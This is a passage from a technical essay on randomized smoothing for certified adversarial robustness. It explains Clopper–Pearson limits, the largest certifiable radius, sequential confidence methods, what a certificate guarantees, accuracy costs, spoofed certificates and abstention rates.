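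R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. This is useful for planning how many copies to draw, but it shouldn't replace the exact limit. For the running example with 1,000 copies it predicts a radius of 1.03, and Clopper–Pearson gives only 0.99.

The certified radius is more sensitive to the number of copies when p_A is high. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a small first sample to set the number of copies for each input. In one illustration, inputs with p_A = 0.51 and p_A = 0.99 get 35,000 and 65,000 copies instead of 50,000 each. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the method cut certification time from 962 to 250 minutes, and no radius fell by more than about 0.05.

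Chen and colleagues' algorithm has a statistical fault. It uses the first draws to choose both the class and the sample size, then includes them in the final count and applies the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit. The binomial proof doesn't cover this reuse of draws. Counting only fresh draws would restore the guarantee and keep most of the reduction in sample size.

### The largest radius a sample can certify

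If every one of the n votes goes to ĉ, then k = n and the Clopper–Pearson equation becomes pⁿ = α. The lower limit is α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is about 0.999931, so the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ. This cap applies even if f returns the same class for every input, in which case the true radius is infinite. At this confidence level, 100,000 identical votes are still consistent with f giving another answer on about 7 in 100,000 noisy copies.

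The cap explains why certified accuracy in published results declines slowly with the radius and then drops straight to zero. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5, the cap was 1.906, and certified accuracy was 29 percent at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. It fell to zero because a sample of that size can't certify a radius above the cap, not because all the photographs became fragile at that distance.

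For example, *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) smooths perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that platforms use to recognize altered copies of an image. It reports a mean certified radius of 0.2993 for seven of the eight hash systems tested. That is also the cap for the paper's settings of σ = 0.10, n = 5,000 and α = 0.001. Essentially every vote agreed, so the equal radii reflect the number of copies drawn and can't be used to rank the seven systems, some of which might be far more robust than others.

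Lowering α has little effect on the cap. For large n, α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so the cap depends on α only through its logarithm. Moving from α = 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ makes failure a million times less likely but only triples ln(1/α), which lowers the cap about as much as cutting the sample to a third of its size would. The cap falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. In the running example with 100,000 copies, the certified radius falls from 1.145 to 1.128. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little when they varied α.

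Large radii, by contrast, require a great many copies. Even with unanimous votes and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 copies, 4σ takes about 218,000, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues estimated roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is right only as an order of magnitude. At their speed of 110 seconds per 100,000 copies, 5σ would take more than seven hours for a single photograph. Raising σ is usually a better way to get a larger radius, as long as f can still classify the noisier images.

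### What a failure looks like

In the running example, the failures allowed by the 0.001 failure probability are usually small. p_low exceeds the true probability of 0.99 only if "heron" gets at least 99,097 votes, and a count that high usually passes the threshold by only a few votes. More than nine in ten of these failures would overstate the radius by less than 0.005.

The probability of an error falls quickly as the error grows. CERTIFY overstates the radius by at least 1 percent only if 846 or fewer votes go against "heron" when the expected number is 1,000, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. It overstates the radius by at least 5 percent only if 646 or fewer votes go against "heron", which has a probability of around 10⁻³³.

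CERTIFY has a realistic chance of certifying the wrong label only when that label's true probability is very close to 0.5. If a class has a true probability of 0.49, its chance of getting the 50,490 votes it needs is less than one in 10²⁰. A class at 0.4999 has a realistic chance, but if it were certified, its radius would almost certainly be tiny. Small samples allow larger errors. With 100 copies and a true probability of 0.9, all the votes go to that class about 3 times in 100,000, and CERTIFY then returns a radius of 1.50σ when the exact formula gives 1.28σ.

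An overstated p_A doesn't always make the certificate false, because g may keep its label well past the exact radius. The certificate is false only if the label changes within the radius that CERTIFY returned.

These calculations assume that each vote uses an independent draw from the right noise distribution. A bug in the code or a faulty random number generator could cause errors of any size, and α doesn't account for them.

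### What α describes

Like any confidence level, α describes the procedure before it draws its samples, not a finished result. In the running example, where we know the true probability, a run with 99,000 votes for "heron" gives a correct limit and a run with 99,100 gives an incorrect one, so neither limit has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. For a real photograph, the true probability is unknown, but α is still not the probability that a finished certificate is false.

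Every certificate issued for the input split evenly between heron and crane is false. The guarantee is that CERTIFY will issue one in at most 0.1 percent of runs and abstain in the rest. Calculating how likely a given certificate is to be true would also require knowing how common such inputs are, which neither CERTIFY nor the radius theorem establishes.

### Randomizing the interval

Statisticians call Clopper–Pearson "exact" because its guarantee needs no approximation, but it is usually more conservative than α requires. A sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible counts, and so only n + 1 possible limits. In Voráček's example with n = 2 and α = 0.05, the lower limit is 0, 0.025 or 0.224 for zero, one or two successes. The limit is allowed to be wrong 5 percent of the time, but it is correct 99 percent of the time if the true probability is 0.1, and always correct if the true probability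 is above 0.224.

The same thing happens in smoothing whenever p_A is above α^(1/n). Voráček fixes it by adding one more random number, W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The new lower limit is the value of p that solves

P(Bin(n, p) > k) + W · P(Bin(n, p) = k) = α.

This moves the limit to a random point between the ordinary limits for k and k + 1 votes. The resulting interval contains p with probability exactly 1 − α for every p. Voráček uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma again to prove that no other valid interval is better at excluding values of p that are too low.

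The gain is largest near the cap. When all n votes agree, the equation becomes W · pⁿ = α, and the limit rises from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and W = 0.5, the radius goes from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If W is below α, the procedure rules out every value of p below 1, and the formula gives an infinite radius. With unanimous votes, this happens once in a thousand runs. The confidence level is still correct for the procedure as a whole, but an infinite radius is absurd, and nobody should rely on that particular certificate.

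### Estimating the runner-up as well

Because CERTIFY uses the two-class formula, it has to abstain when the top class has less than half the probability. Voráček avoids this by estimating the runner-up's probability separately, using part of α for a lower bound on p_A and the rest for an upper bound on p_B. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the votes also determine which two classes to compare, α must be divided by the number of classes rather than by two. This seems right if the same votes choose the top class. If a separate pilot sample has already fixed the top class, Voráček's split can be defended. The rival class with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper limit is at least as high, and one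 limit is enough to cover p_B.

Delattre and colleagues also offer a correction that reduces the certified radius less. They use a pilot sample to merge the classes with few votes into one group, then draw fresh votes and divide α among the small number of groups that remain. Their method should help most when there are few copies, because the radius depends only weakly on α. With 100,000 copies, even dividing α by the 1,000 classes of ImageNet reduces the radius only slightly.

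### Stopping early

Often a developer only needs to know whether an input is robust at a chosen radius, and a few copies may be enough to tell. Voráček describes two problems with a fixed n. After 10 copies it may be obvious that an input won't qualify, so the other 99,990 are wasted. Or 100,000 copies may fall just short of certifying the input, and the developer would like to draw more.

The ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit does not guarantee its stated confidence level if the developer checks the votes and then decides whether to continue. Suppose the developer computes it after 1,000 copies and, if the result is disappointing, again after 100,000. Each limit can be wrong with probability up to 0.001. The first 1,000 votes are only 1 percent of the later total, so the two errors are nearly independent, and the chance of at least one can be close to 0.002. A developer who kept drawing copies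 of an evenly split input and checked after each one would be certain to certify it eventually.

One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide α among them. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues checks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies and allows each check a failure probability of α/4. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all the intervals contain the true p at once, so one can stop at any time, for any reason.

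**Dividing α among unlimited intervals.** Voráček's simpler construction computes a new interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ copies, it allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α over all k, so the total chance of failure is at most α however long sampling continues. Using only powers of two keeps the number of intervals small. After 131,072 copies of the running example, the seventeenth interval is allowed a failure probability of only α/306, but it still certifies a radius of about 1.140. A single interval planned for that sample size would certify 1.147.

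**Betting against each candidate.** In the second construction, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each vote. To test a candidate value p, the game pays 1/p times the stake if the vote goes to ĉ and 1/(1 − p) times the stake if it doesn't. If p is the true probability, the game is fair, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's wealth then has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. If it does reach 1/α (1,000 units when α = 0.001), we can discard that p.

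Before each vote, the gambler bets a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on ĉ and the rest against it, where H is the number of votes for ĉ among the t votes so far. The bets don't depend on p, so the same bets test every candidate value of p. If all the votes go to ĉ, the gambler rules out p = ½ after 13 votes. A fixed sample would need 10 votes, but the gambler needs three more in this case to be free to stop at any time.

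*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), which applies the same idea to testing systems with the help of simulators, notes that the bet is the only part of the construction the designer can choose. The gambler must place each bet before seeing the next vote. A bad betting strategy makes the intervals wider, but they remain valid.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček's betting method needed 531 copies on average to decide whether an input was robust at radius 0.5, and Horváth's method needed 1,976. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The savings depend on the network. After Voráček retrained it, the averages were 2,206 and 4,150 at radius 0.5, and 3,932 and 4,760 at radius 2. All of these are far below 100,000, but checking one fixed radius is easier than finding the largest radius an input supports, which still requires a large sample.

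More recent papers have adopted the idea, but it has not replaced the standard procedure. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses betting sequences for smoothed classifiers that average confidence scores instead of counting votes. Lin and colleagues (2026) still describe the typical implementation as a small pilot sample, a much larger count and a Clopper–Pearson limit.

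Early stopping can also be useless when samples are very expensive. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) considers systems that a developer can afford to query only 20 times per question. With an allowed failure probability of 5 percent, its stopping rule can't certify the most common answer before the 53rd query, even if all the answers agree, so it never stops sampling early. This is partly because the rule relies on a loose inequality. For an answer chosen in advance, Voráček's betting method would rule out a probability of one half after seven unanimous votes.

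## What does a certificate say, and about which model?

For the heron photograph, CERTIFY might return "heron" and a radius of 1.145. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that gives this output a precise meaning:

*For a given input x, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, if CERTIFY returns a class ĉ and a radius R, then g(x + δ) = ĉ for every perturbation δ with Euclidean norm below R.*

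The input comes first because the user has to choose it before drawing the noise. The probability is therefore only over the noise draws. The input, its true label, the network and the attacker's choice of perturbation are not random in this statement.

Because of the "if," an abstention never counts as a failure. In symbols, the guarantee is

P( CERTIFY abstains, or g(x + δ) = ĉ whenever ‖δ‖ < R ) ≥ 1 − α.

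A procedure that abstained on every photograph would satisfy this guarantee but be useless. The guarantee does not cover how often CERTIFY returns an answer, which depends on f, σ and the number of copies.

### One chance for all perturbations

The probability applies to the claim about all perturbations shorter than R taken together, so the result of a single run of CERTIFY is either correct for all of them or wrong for at least one.

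A guarantee with the order reversed, which held with high probability for each perturbation separately, would be much less useful. Suppose a developer ran a separate random test on each of 1,000 perturbed versions of a photograph, with a 0.1 percent chance of error per test. Each result would be reliable on its own, but the chance of at least one error could be as high as 63 percent, and an attacker needs only one. The ball around the photograph also contains infinitely many perturbations, so no list could cover it.

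CERTIFY avoids this problem because it estimates only one number, the probability that f returns ĉ on noisy copies of x. If the lower limit p_low is at or below the true probability, the radius theorem guarantees that g returns ĉ throughout the ball, with no further chance of error. If the certificate is true, an attacker therefore cannot change g's prediction inside the radius, even by studying f, σ, the certificate and the noise draws that produced it before choosing δ.

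### Three ways to misread it

With α = 0.001, people can easily attach the figure of 99.9 percent to the wrong thing.

The 0.1 percent limits how often the noise draws produce a false certificate. It doesn't mean that 99.9 percent of attacks fail. If the certificate is true, every attack on g within R fails, but if it is false, some perturbation within R succeeds, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

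A guarantee that a classifier withstands some share of small perturbations, even a share far above 99.9 percent, would also be very weak, because an attacker can choose one of the others. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary lies 0.5 away from a 224-by-224 color image, and an attacker may use any perturbation of norm up to 1. The attacker can cross the boundary by moving straight toward it. Yet fewer than one in 10^9,000 of the allowed perturbations cross it, because they fill a ball in 150,528 dimensions, and almost none of such a ball's volume lies far from the center in any one direction.

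The guarantee doesn't involve the true label, so it is also a mistake to read it as a 99.9 percent probability that the predicted label is right. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 in their main ImageNet experiments, and at σ = 0.25 CERTIFY returned the right class for 67 percent of the photographs.

It is also wrong to call the network 99.9 percent robust, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the network, and only at one input. Within a given radius of that input, either some perturbation changes g's answer or none does, so a percentage doesn't apply. For a whole test set, the natural percentage is certified accuracy.

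### Four things that share a name

People often call all of the following "the classifier" or "the smoothed model."

| | What it does | Runs of the network per input | Random? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Labels one image | 1 | Usually not | None |
| g | Returns the class f is most likely to give under noise | Nobody can compute it exactly | No | Constant within the exact radius |
| PREDICT | Estimates g's answer from a vote | 100 to 10,000 | Yes | Returns a class other than g's with probability at most α |
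| CERTIFY | Estimates g's answer and a radius | 100,100 | Yes | Returns a false certificate with probability at most α |

Cohen and colleagues used these run counts. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 100 copies, which is fast enough to answer users, while CERTIFY is much slower and mainly a tool for testing. PREDICT abstains when the vote is too close.

Both procedures only approximate g. A certificate for "heron" means that g returns "heron" throughout the ball. Whether a particular vote in a deployed system also returns "heron" depends on the noise drawn for that vote.

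### The certificate leaves f unprotected

CERTIFY runs f only on noisy copies of the photograph, and these copies are almost never close to the original. In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and a 224-by-224 color image, the chance that a noisy copy falls within 1.163 of the original is less than one in 10^300,000.

Suppose someone changed f to return "umbrella" for every image within 1.163 of the heron photograph and left it unchanged elsewhere. The probability of "heron" under noise would stay at 0.99 to hundreds of thousands of decimal places. CERTIFY would return the same class and radius, and the certificate would still be true, because g would still return "heron" throughout the ball. But f would be wrong about every image the certificate covers, including the clean photograph.

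Ordinary adversarial perturbations pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Random noise almost never hits the regions near the photograph where they lie, so p_A can be high even when there are many such regions.

This matters when a developer certifies a test set with CERTIFY and then, to save computing time, answers users with one clean pass through f. That system has no guarantee. Even without an attacker, f's answer may differ from the certified one. An f trained on noisy images may well resist attacks better than an ordinary network, and some researchers have proposed such training as a defense on its own. But the claim that f is robust would be empirical and would need testing against attacks, as with any other uncertified defense.

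Two-class linear classifiers are an exception. Smoothing doesn't change their predictions, so a certificate for g is also a certificate for f.

With three classes, even linear classifiers can differ from their smoothed versions. Suppose the input is a single number and f returns A below −0.1, C above 0.1, and B in between. At 0.05, f returns B. With σ = 0.5, f returns C on 46 percent of the noisy copies, A on 38 percent and B on 16 percent, so g returns C. CERTIFY would almost always abstain, because no class has more than half the probability.

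If f is a linear classifier, a true certificate from CERTIFY also holds for f. When an input lies outside a class's region, a flat boundary separates it from the region, so at most half of the noise can fall inside. If the class's probability under noise is above one half, the input must therefore be inside the region, and f agrees with g. This argument needs each class's region to be convex, with no dents or holes, and a deep network's regions generally aren't.

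### The cost in accuracy

A developer who wants the guarantee has to answer with an estimate of g, and g is usually less accurate than an ordinary network on unperturbed images. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet in 2019, all in percent:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
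| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

Better networks have reduced this loss of accuracy without removing it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) started from a classifier that labels 88.6 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. After smoothing with a one-step diffusion denoiser, accuracy on unperturbed images was 69.6 percent at σ = 1.0, 55.2 percent at σ = 1.5 and 46.8 percent at σ = 2.0. The best of the alternatives they tried reached 70.0, 60.0 and 48.0 percent. They used only 250 images, so each number could be off by several points, but the loss is far larger than that.

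These accuracies aren't directly comparable with those in the 2019 table, where an image counts only if CERTIFY returned the right class. By that stricter count, the best 2025 result at σ = 1.0 was 62.0 percent, up from 44 percent in 2019. The 2025 classifier was also much stronger, so the comparison doesn't isolate progress in smoothing.

The loss arises because f has to classify noisy images, which are unlike ordinary photographs. Cohen and colleagues point out that, at moderately high σ, the distributions of natural images and their noisy copies barely overlap.

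Adding noise to the training images is a reasonable way to raise p_A, and the reason is short. Let s be the probability that the network itself assigns to the correct class on a noisy copy. Ideally, training would increase the logarithm of the average of s over the noise, since that average is a smooth stand-in for the share of correct votes. Ordinary training on noisy images increases the average of log s. By Jensen's inequality,

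log E[s] ≥ E[log s],

so ordinary training pushes up a lower limit on the desired quantity. Cohen and colleagues also tried training at noise levels different from the σ used in g. Certified accuracy fell, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

Lin and colleagues object that this requirement weakens one of the method's main attractions, its generality. A company that wants useful certificates for an existing network often has to retrain it first, which takes computing time and can reduce accuracy on clean images.

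In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed placing a denoiser D in front of a pretrained classifier f. The base classifier in the theorem is then the composition f(D(·)), and g is its smoothed version. The certificate therefore applies to g, not to the pretrained classifier or the denoiser alone.

The denoiser's mistakes become part of the base classifier too. Hedayatnia and colleagues write out what happens in the one-step diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so if ε is the actual noise and ε̂ the estimate, the classifier receives

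x + (ε − ε̂).

Any noise that the denoiser estimates incorrectly remains in the image. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised copy grew steadily with the noise level σ. A classifier trained on clean photographs therefore still receives images somewhat unlike its training data, especially at the noise levels needed for large radii.

Higher resolution can increase the certified radius, but not the visible change it covers. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, one can double σ, average each two-by-two block, and get the same predictions with twice the radius. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the classifier receives noise at the same level as before. But copying a perturbation onto the finer grid repeats each value four times, which doubles its Euclidean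 norm, so the doubled radius covers the same visible change.

**Smoothing only some inputs.** In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) recover much of the lost accuracy by combining a smoothed classifier with an ordinary network. A selector chooses which one labels each image. They smooth the selector too, because otherwise an attacker might perturb an image to send it to the unprotected network. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the smoothed classifier's, and each estimate is allowed a failure probability of α/2. When the selector chooses the ordinary network, the system returns its label with a radius of zero.

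On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier alone correctly labeled 57.2 percent of unperturbed images, the ordinary network 83.4 percent, and the combination 80.0 percent at one setting. At that setting, the combination's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 28.2 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for the smoothed classifier alone. This is an honest way to use an ordinary network without added noise, since the images it classifies get no certificate.

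### A certified answer can be wrong

When Cohen and colleagues test PREDICT, they call an answer "accurate" if it matches g and "correct" if it matches the true label. In the ImageNet test where PREDICT gave a wrong label for 30 percent of the images, almost all of those labels were accurate, meaning that g's own label was wrong. Lowering α or drawing more copies can't correct such errors, because they aren't sampling errors.

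Elan Rosenfeld, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, draws the same distinction between constancy and correctness in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), and argues that constancy can be valuable by itself. That work treats the whole training process as the function to smooth and certifies that nobody could have changed a particular answer by flipping a limited number of training labels. If a certified loan or parole decision is wrong, Rosenfeld writes, "it would have been wrong anyways," but the certificate still rules out one kind of manipulation.

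The same reasoning applies to a photograph that an attacker may have changed before it reached a deployed system. Suppose the image the system receives has a true certificate of radius R. If the original lies within R of that image, g gives both the same label, so any tampering did not change the label. The certificate implies nothing about an original that lies farther away.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this limit. They made changes to images that are large in Euclidean norm but hard to notice, because they vary smoothly across the picture and mostly lighten or darken it without altering the color balance. They chose these changes to make the smoothed classifier give a wrong label consistently under noise. In one case, it labeled a black swan a "hook" with a large certified radius. They call such certificates "spoofed."

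On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the mean certified radius was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. The altered images also had the larger mean radius at the other three noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues make the same general claim for ImageNet, but their results support it only at σ = 0.25, and barely. At σ = 0.5 the means were 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for unaltered ones, and at σ = 1.0 they were 0.64 and 1.04. To save computing time, they tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

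None of this contradicts the theorem, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the altered image lies farther from the original than the certified distance. If both certificates are true and the labels differ, the distance between the images must be at least the sum of the two radii. Otherwise the balls would overlap, and g would have to give two answers at the same point. In one of their ImageNet examples, the original had a radius of 0.13 and the altered image 0.24, so the images must be at least 0.37 apart.

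The attack works against people who take a large radius as a sign that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns more generally that adversarial examples can have certificates too, so a certificate can't be used to distinguish them from clean images, and presenting it as protection may give users a false sense of security. The criticism is fair as far as it concerns how certificates are presented. A system that needs to detect tampering of any size needs another check.

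### Attacks just outside the radius

For a two-class linear classifier, an attacker can always succeed just outside R. To see how a neural network compares, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They ran CERTIFY with α = 0.01, kept the images that it labeled correctly and certified at some radius R, and searched for perturbations that changed g's prediction. They succeeded for 17 percent of these images within 1.5R and 53 percent within 2R.

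For about half of the images, then, the certified radius was more than half of the true one. The actual share may be higher, because the attack was fairly simple and a stronger one could raise both percentages. The attack took 20 steps, estimated the best direction at each step from 1,000 noisy copies, and tried to lower the network's average score for the right class instead of directly changing which class won the vote. When the attack failed, the true radius may have been much larger, or the search may have missed a perturbation that works.

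A published radius can even help an attacker, who can skip perturbations shorter than R because none of them can change g's answer. *Et Tu Certifications* describes an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack found the smallest successful perturbation 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10 percent.

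## When does the procedure decline to answer?

g returns a class for every input, except when there is an exact tie. But CERTIFY and PREDICT can abstain, because each uses a finite sample of f's votes, which is sometimes not enough to determine which class g returns. Abstention therefore comes from the sampling layer and depends on the number of noisy copies, α and the noise drawn in that run, so the same photograph can get an answer in one run but not in another.

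### Two rules for abstaining

CERTIFY abstains when p_low, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the guessed class, is not above one half. Often this happens because the class's true probability is only slightly above one half. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a class with a true probability of 0.501 gets too few votes about 99 percent of the time. More copies would eventually raise the bound above one half in that case, but they would not help if the pilot sample had guessed the wrong class or if the most probable class had a probability below one half.

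PREDICT returns no radius, so it only has to establish which class is ahead. It works as follows.

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
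4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose 100 votes are split between "heron" and "crane," with α = 0.001. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a split of 66 to 34 or more uneven with probability 0.0018, which is above α, and a split of 67 to 33 or more uneven with probability 0.0009, which is below it. PREDICT therefore abstains unless the leader has at least 67 votes. The required share falls as the sample grows, to 55.3% of 1,000 votes and 51.66% of 10,000.

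The test uses only the votes for the top two classes. If "heron" gets 31 of 100 votes, "crane" gets 9, and no other class gets more than 9, the p-value is 0.0007 and PREDICT returns "heron."

The test comes from *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016), which studies when a poll establishes that its leader is really ahead. In one example, a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans gave Donald Trump about 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. A fair coin flipped 490 times splits at least that unevenly with probability 0.006. The poll therefore established Trump's lead at the 5 percent level, although 69 percent of respondents had not chosen him. PREDICT would abstain on the same counts with α = 0.001.

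### Why PREDICT is wrong at most a fraction α of the time

Cohen and colleagues proved that PREDICT returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. For that to happen, a wrong class has to win the vote and the test has to come out decisive. So

P(wrong answer) = P(a wrong class wins) · P(the test is decisive, given that a wrong class wins).

The first factor is at most 1, and Hung and Fithian's theorem limits the second to α.

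The test needs to compare only the two leading classes, even though g's class might be in third place. If the winner is wrong, g's class has at most as many votes as the runner-up, so a winner that passes the test against the runner-up would also pass it against g's class. That is unlikely, because each vote for either the winner or g's class had at most an even chance of going to the wrong one.

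With two classes, this is enough for a proof, because the wrong class can reach the required count with probability at most α/2, the chance of an extreme split in one particular direction. With 1,000 classes, adding up α/2 for each of the 999 wrong ones would give a useless bound. Hung and Fithian instead bound, for each wrong class, the probability that the test is decisive given that this class wins. Only one class can win, so the overall probability is a weighted average of these conditional probabilities and stays below α.

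The two-sided test requires more votes because the procedure uses the same votes to choose the class and to test it. A class named in advance would need only 66 votes out of 100.

The 2019 proof contains a small mistake: the probability that the test is decisive when a wrong class wins should be "at most α," not "exactly α." Hung and Fithian get an exact level only by adding a random choice when the count falls on the threshold, which PREDICT does not do. With α = 0.001, 100 votes and two almost equally likely classes, the probability is 0.00087, because no whole number of votes gives exactly 0.001. It is lower still when g's class has a clear lead. If the true probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, PREDICT returns the wrong class less than once in ten million runs. The proposition is unaffected because it needs only "at most."

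The proof for PREDICT also has a gap when there are three or more classes, because it relies on Hung and Fithian's theorem. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, showed that the theorem's guarantee, which is conditional on which group wins, can fail when several groups can tie for first place, as vote counts can. Sood's counterexample has three groups of four coin flips each and an error level of 10 percent.

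The effect should be tiny. With 99 votes, 33 of them for a third class, the conditional probability could exceed α by at most about 3 percent of α. With three classes, g's class also wins the vote at least a third of the time, which more than offsets this excess. Sood's example shows that the published argument needs repair, but not that PREDICT makes too many errors.

### Classes that PREDICT can return but CERTIFY can't certify

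Suppose f returns "heron" on 40 percent of the noisy copies, "crane" on 20 percent, and various other birds on the rest. With 1,000 copies, PREDICT will almost certainly return "heron," because it will lead "crane" by about 400 to 200, but CERTIFY will abstain no matter how many copies it draws.

The reason is CERTIFY's shortcut p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, which here allows for a single rival class with a probability of 60 percent. With the exact probabilities, the full radius formula would give 0.147 at σ = 0.5, so the label is stable. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) points out that avoiding this worst-case assumption can help when there are many classes and f is often unsure which is right. The paper also lets the base classifier "abstain" on an altered image when no class scores high enough. That abstention is part of f and is unrelated to sample size.

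Estimating the runner-up separately, as Voráček does, removes some of these abstentions. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) applies Hung and Fithian's test to the pilot sample to identify the top class and the runner-up, then uses 100,000 fresh copies to bound each class's probability. If the test doesn't establish a runner-up, the method uses 1 − p_A as the runner-up's bound. If it doesn't establish a top class, the method abstains.

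This pilot sample has more influence than CERTIFY's. Naming the wrong runner-up can produce a radius that is too large, because some other class may have a higher probability than the one measured. α must include the chance of that mistake.

### How often it happens

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 with α = 0.001. The results, in percent of test images, were:

| Noisy copies per image | Right label | Wrong label | Abstained |
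|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 |

(One sentence in the paper's appendix gives 4 percent for 10,000 copies, but the table beside it and the main text both give 1 percent.)

Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that g got wrong. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, but right answers rose by only 4 points, while wrong answers rose by 7. The time per image rose a hundredfold, to 15 seconds. For ordinary photographs, then, a small sample loses little accuracy, and many of its abstentions avoid wrong answers.

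Abstention rates can be much higher on other data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths language models that classify network traffic as benign or malicious. On one dataset at σ = 0.25, smoothing with equal Gaussian noise in every direction abstained on 68 percent of the samples. Noise adapted to the structure of the traffic reduced this to 8 percent.

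### How papers count abstentions

An abstention by CERTIFY lowers reported certified accuracy exactly as much as a wrong label does. This is the cautious choice, since an abstention comes with no guarantee, but it groups abstentions with wrong labels, and the two call for different remedies.

The traffic study shows why the abstention rate is worth reporting separately. Certified accuracy differed by 72 percentage points between the two kinds of noise, and the 60-point difference in abstentions accounts for most of that. On another of its datasets, the smoothed classifier labeled only 30 to 42 percent of samples correctly, and many of the failures were wrong labels. Drawing more copies might have reduced the abstentions on the first dataset but would not have corrected the wrong labels on the second.

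Abstentions can lower certified accuracy even at radius zero. In Horváth and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at radius zero was 55.4 percent, 1.8 points below the ordinary accuracy.

Leaving abstentions out of the total would inflate accuracy. A procedure that answered only the easiest tenth of a test set could then report nearly perfect accuracy. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified radii to measure how well a model protects its users' inputs, reports abstentions explicitly for this reason. But its tests against actual attacks require the model to return a label every time. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained, and that failure would be counted as a success for the defense.

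### Forcing an abstention

The ImageNet rates describe photographs that nobody has tampered with. An attacker can make abstentions far more common without disproving a single certificate.

A true certificate guarantees that g's class stays ahead everywhere within R, but its lead may be very small near the edge. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could look for a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves the top class with just over half of f's votes and one rival with just under half. The perturbation doesn't change g's answer, but PREDICT can't determine which class is ahead. In the running example, the probability of "heron" may be as low as 0.55 at distance 1.1, and PREDICT with 100 copies would then abstain about 99 percent of the time.

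For a two-class linear classifier, such a perturbation always exists because R is the exact distance to the boundary. For a neural network, the lead may stay large well beyond R, so the attacker may need a larger perturbation or may fail.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a minimum lead as well as the label. The proof of the radius theorem already gives the lowest possible top-class probability at each distance. Subtracting σΦ⁻¹(q) from the two-class radius gives the distance within which that probability is guaranteed to be at least q. In the running example, the probability of "heron" stays at or above 80 percent out to a distance of 0.742, while the label alone is certified out to 1.163. At a probability of 80 percent, PREDICT answers almost every time with 100 copies.

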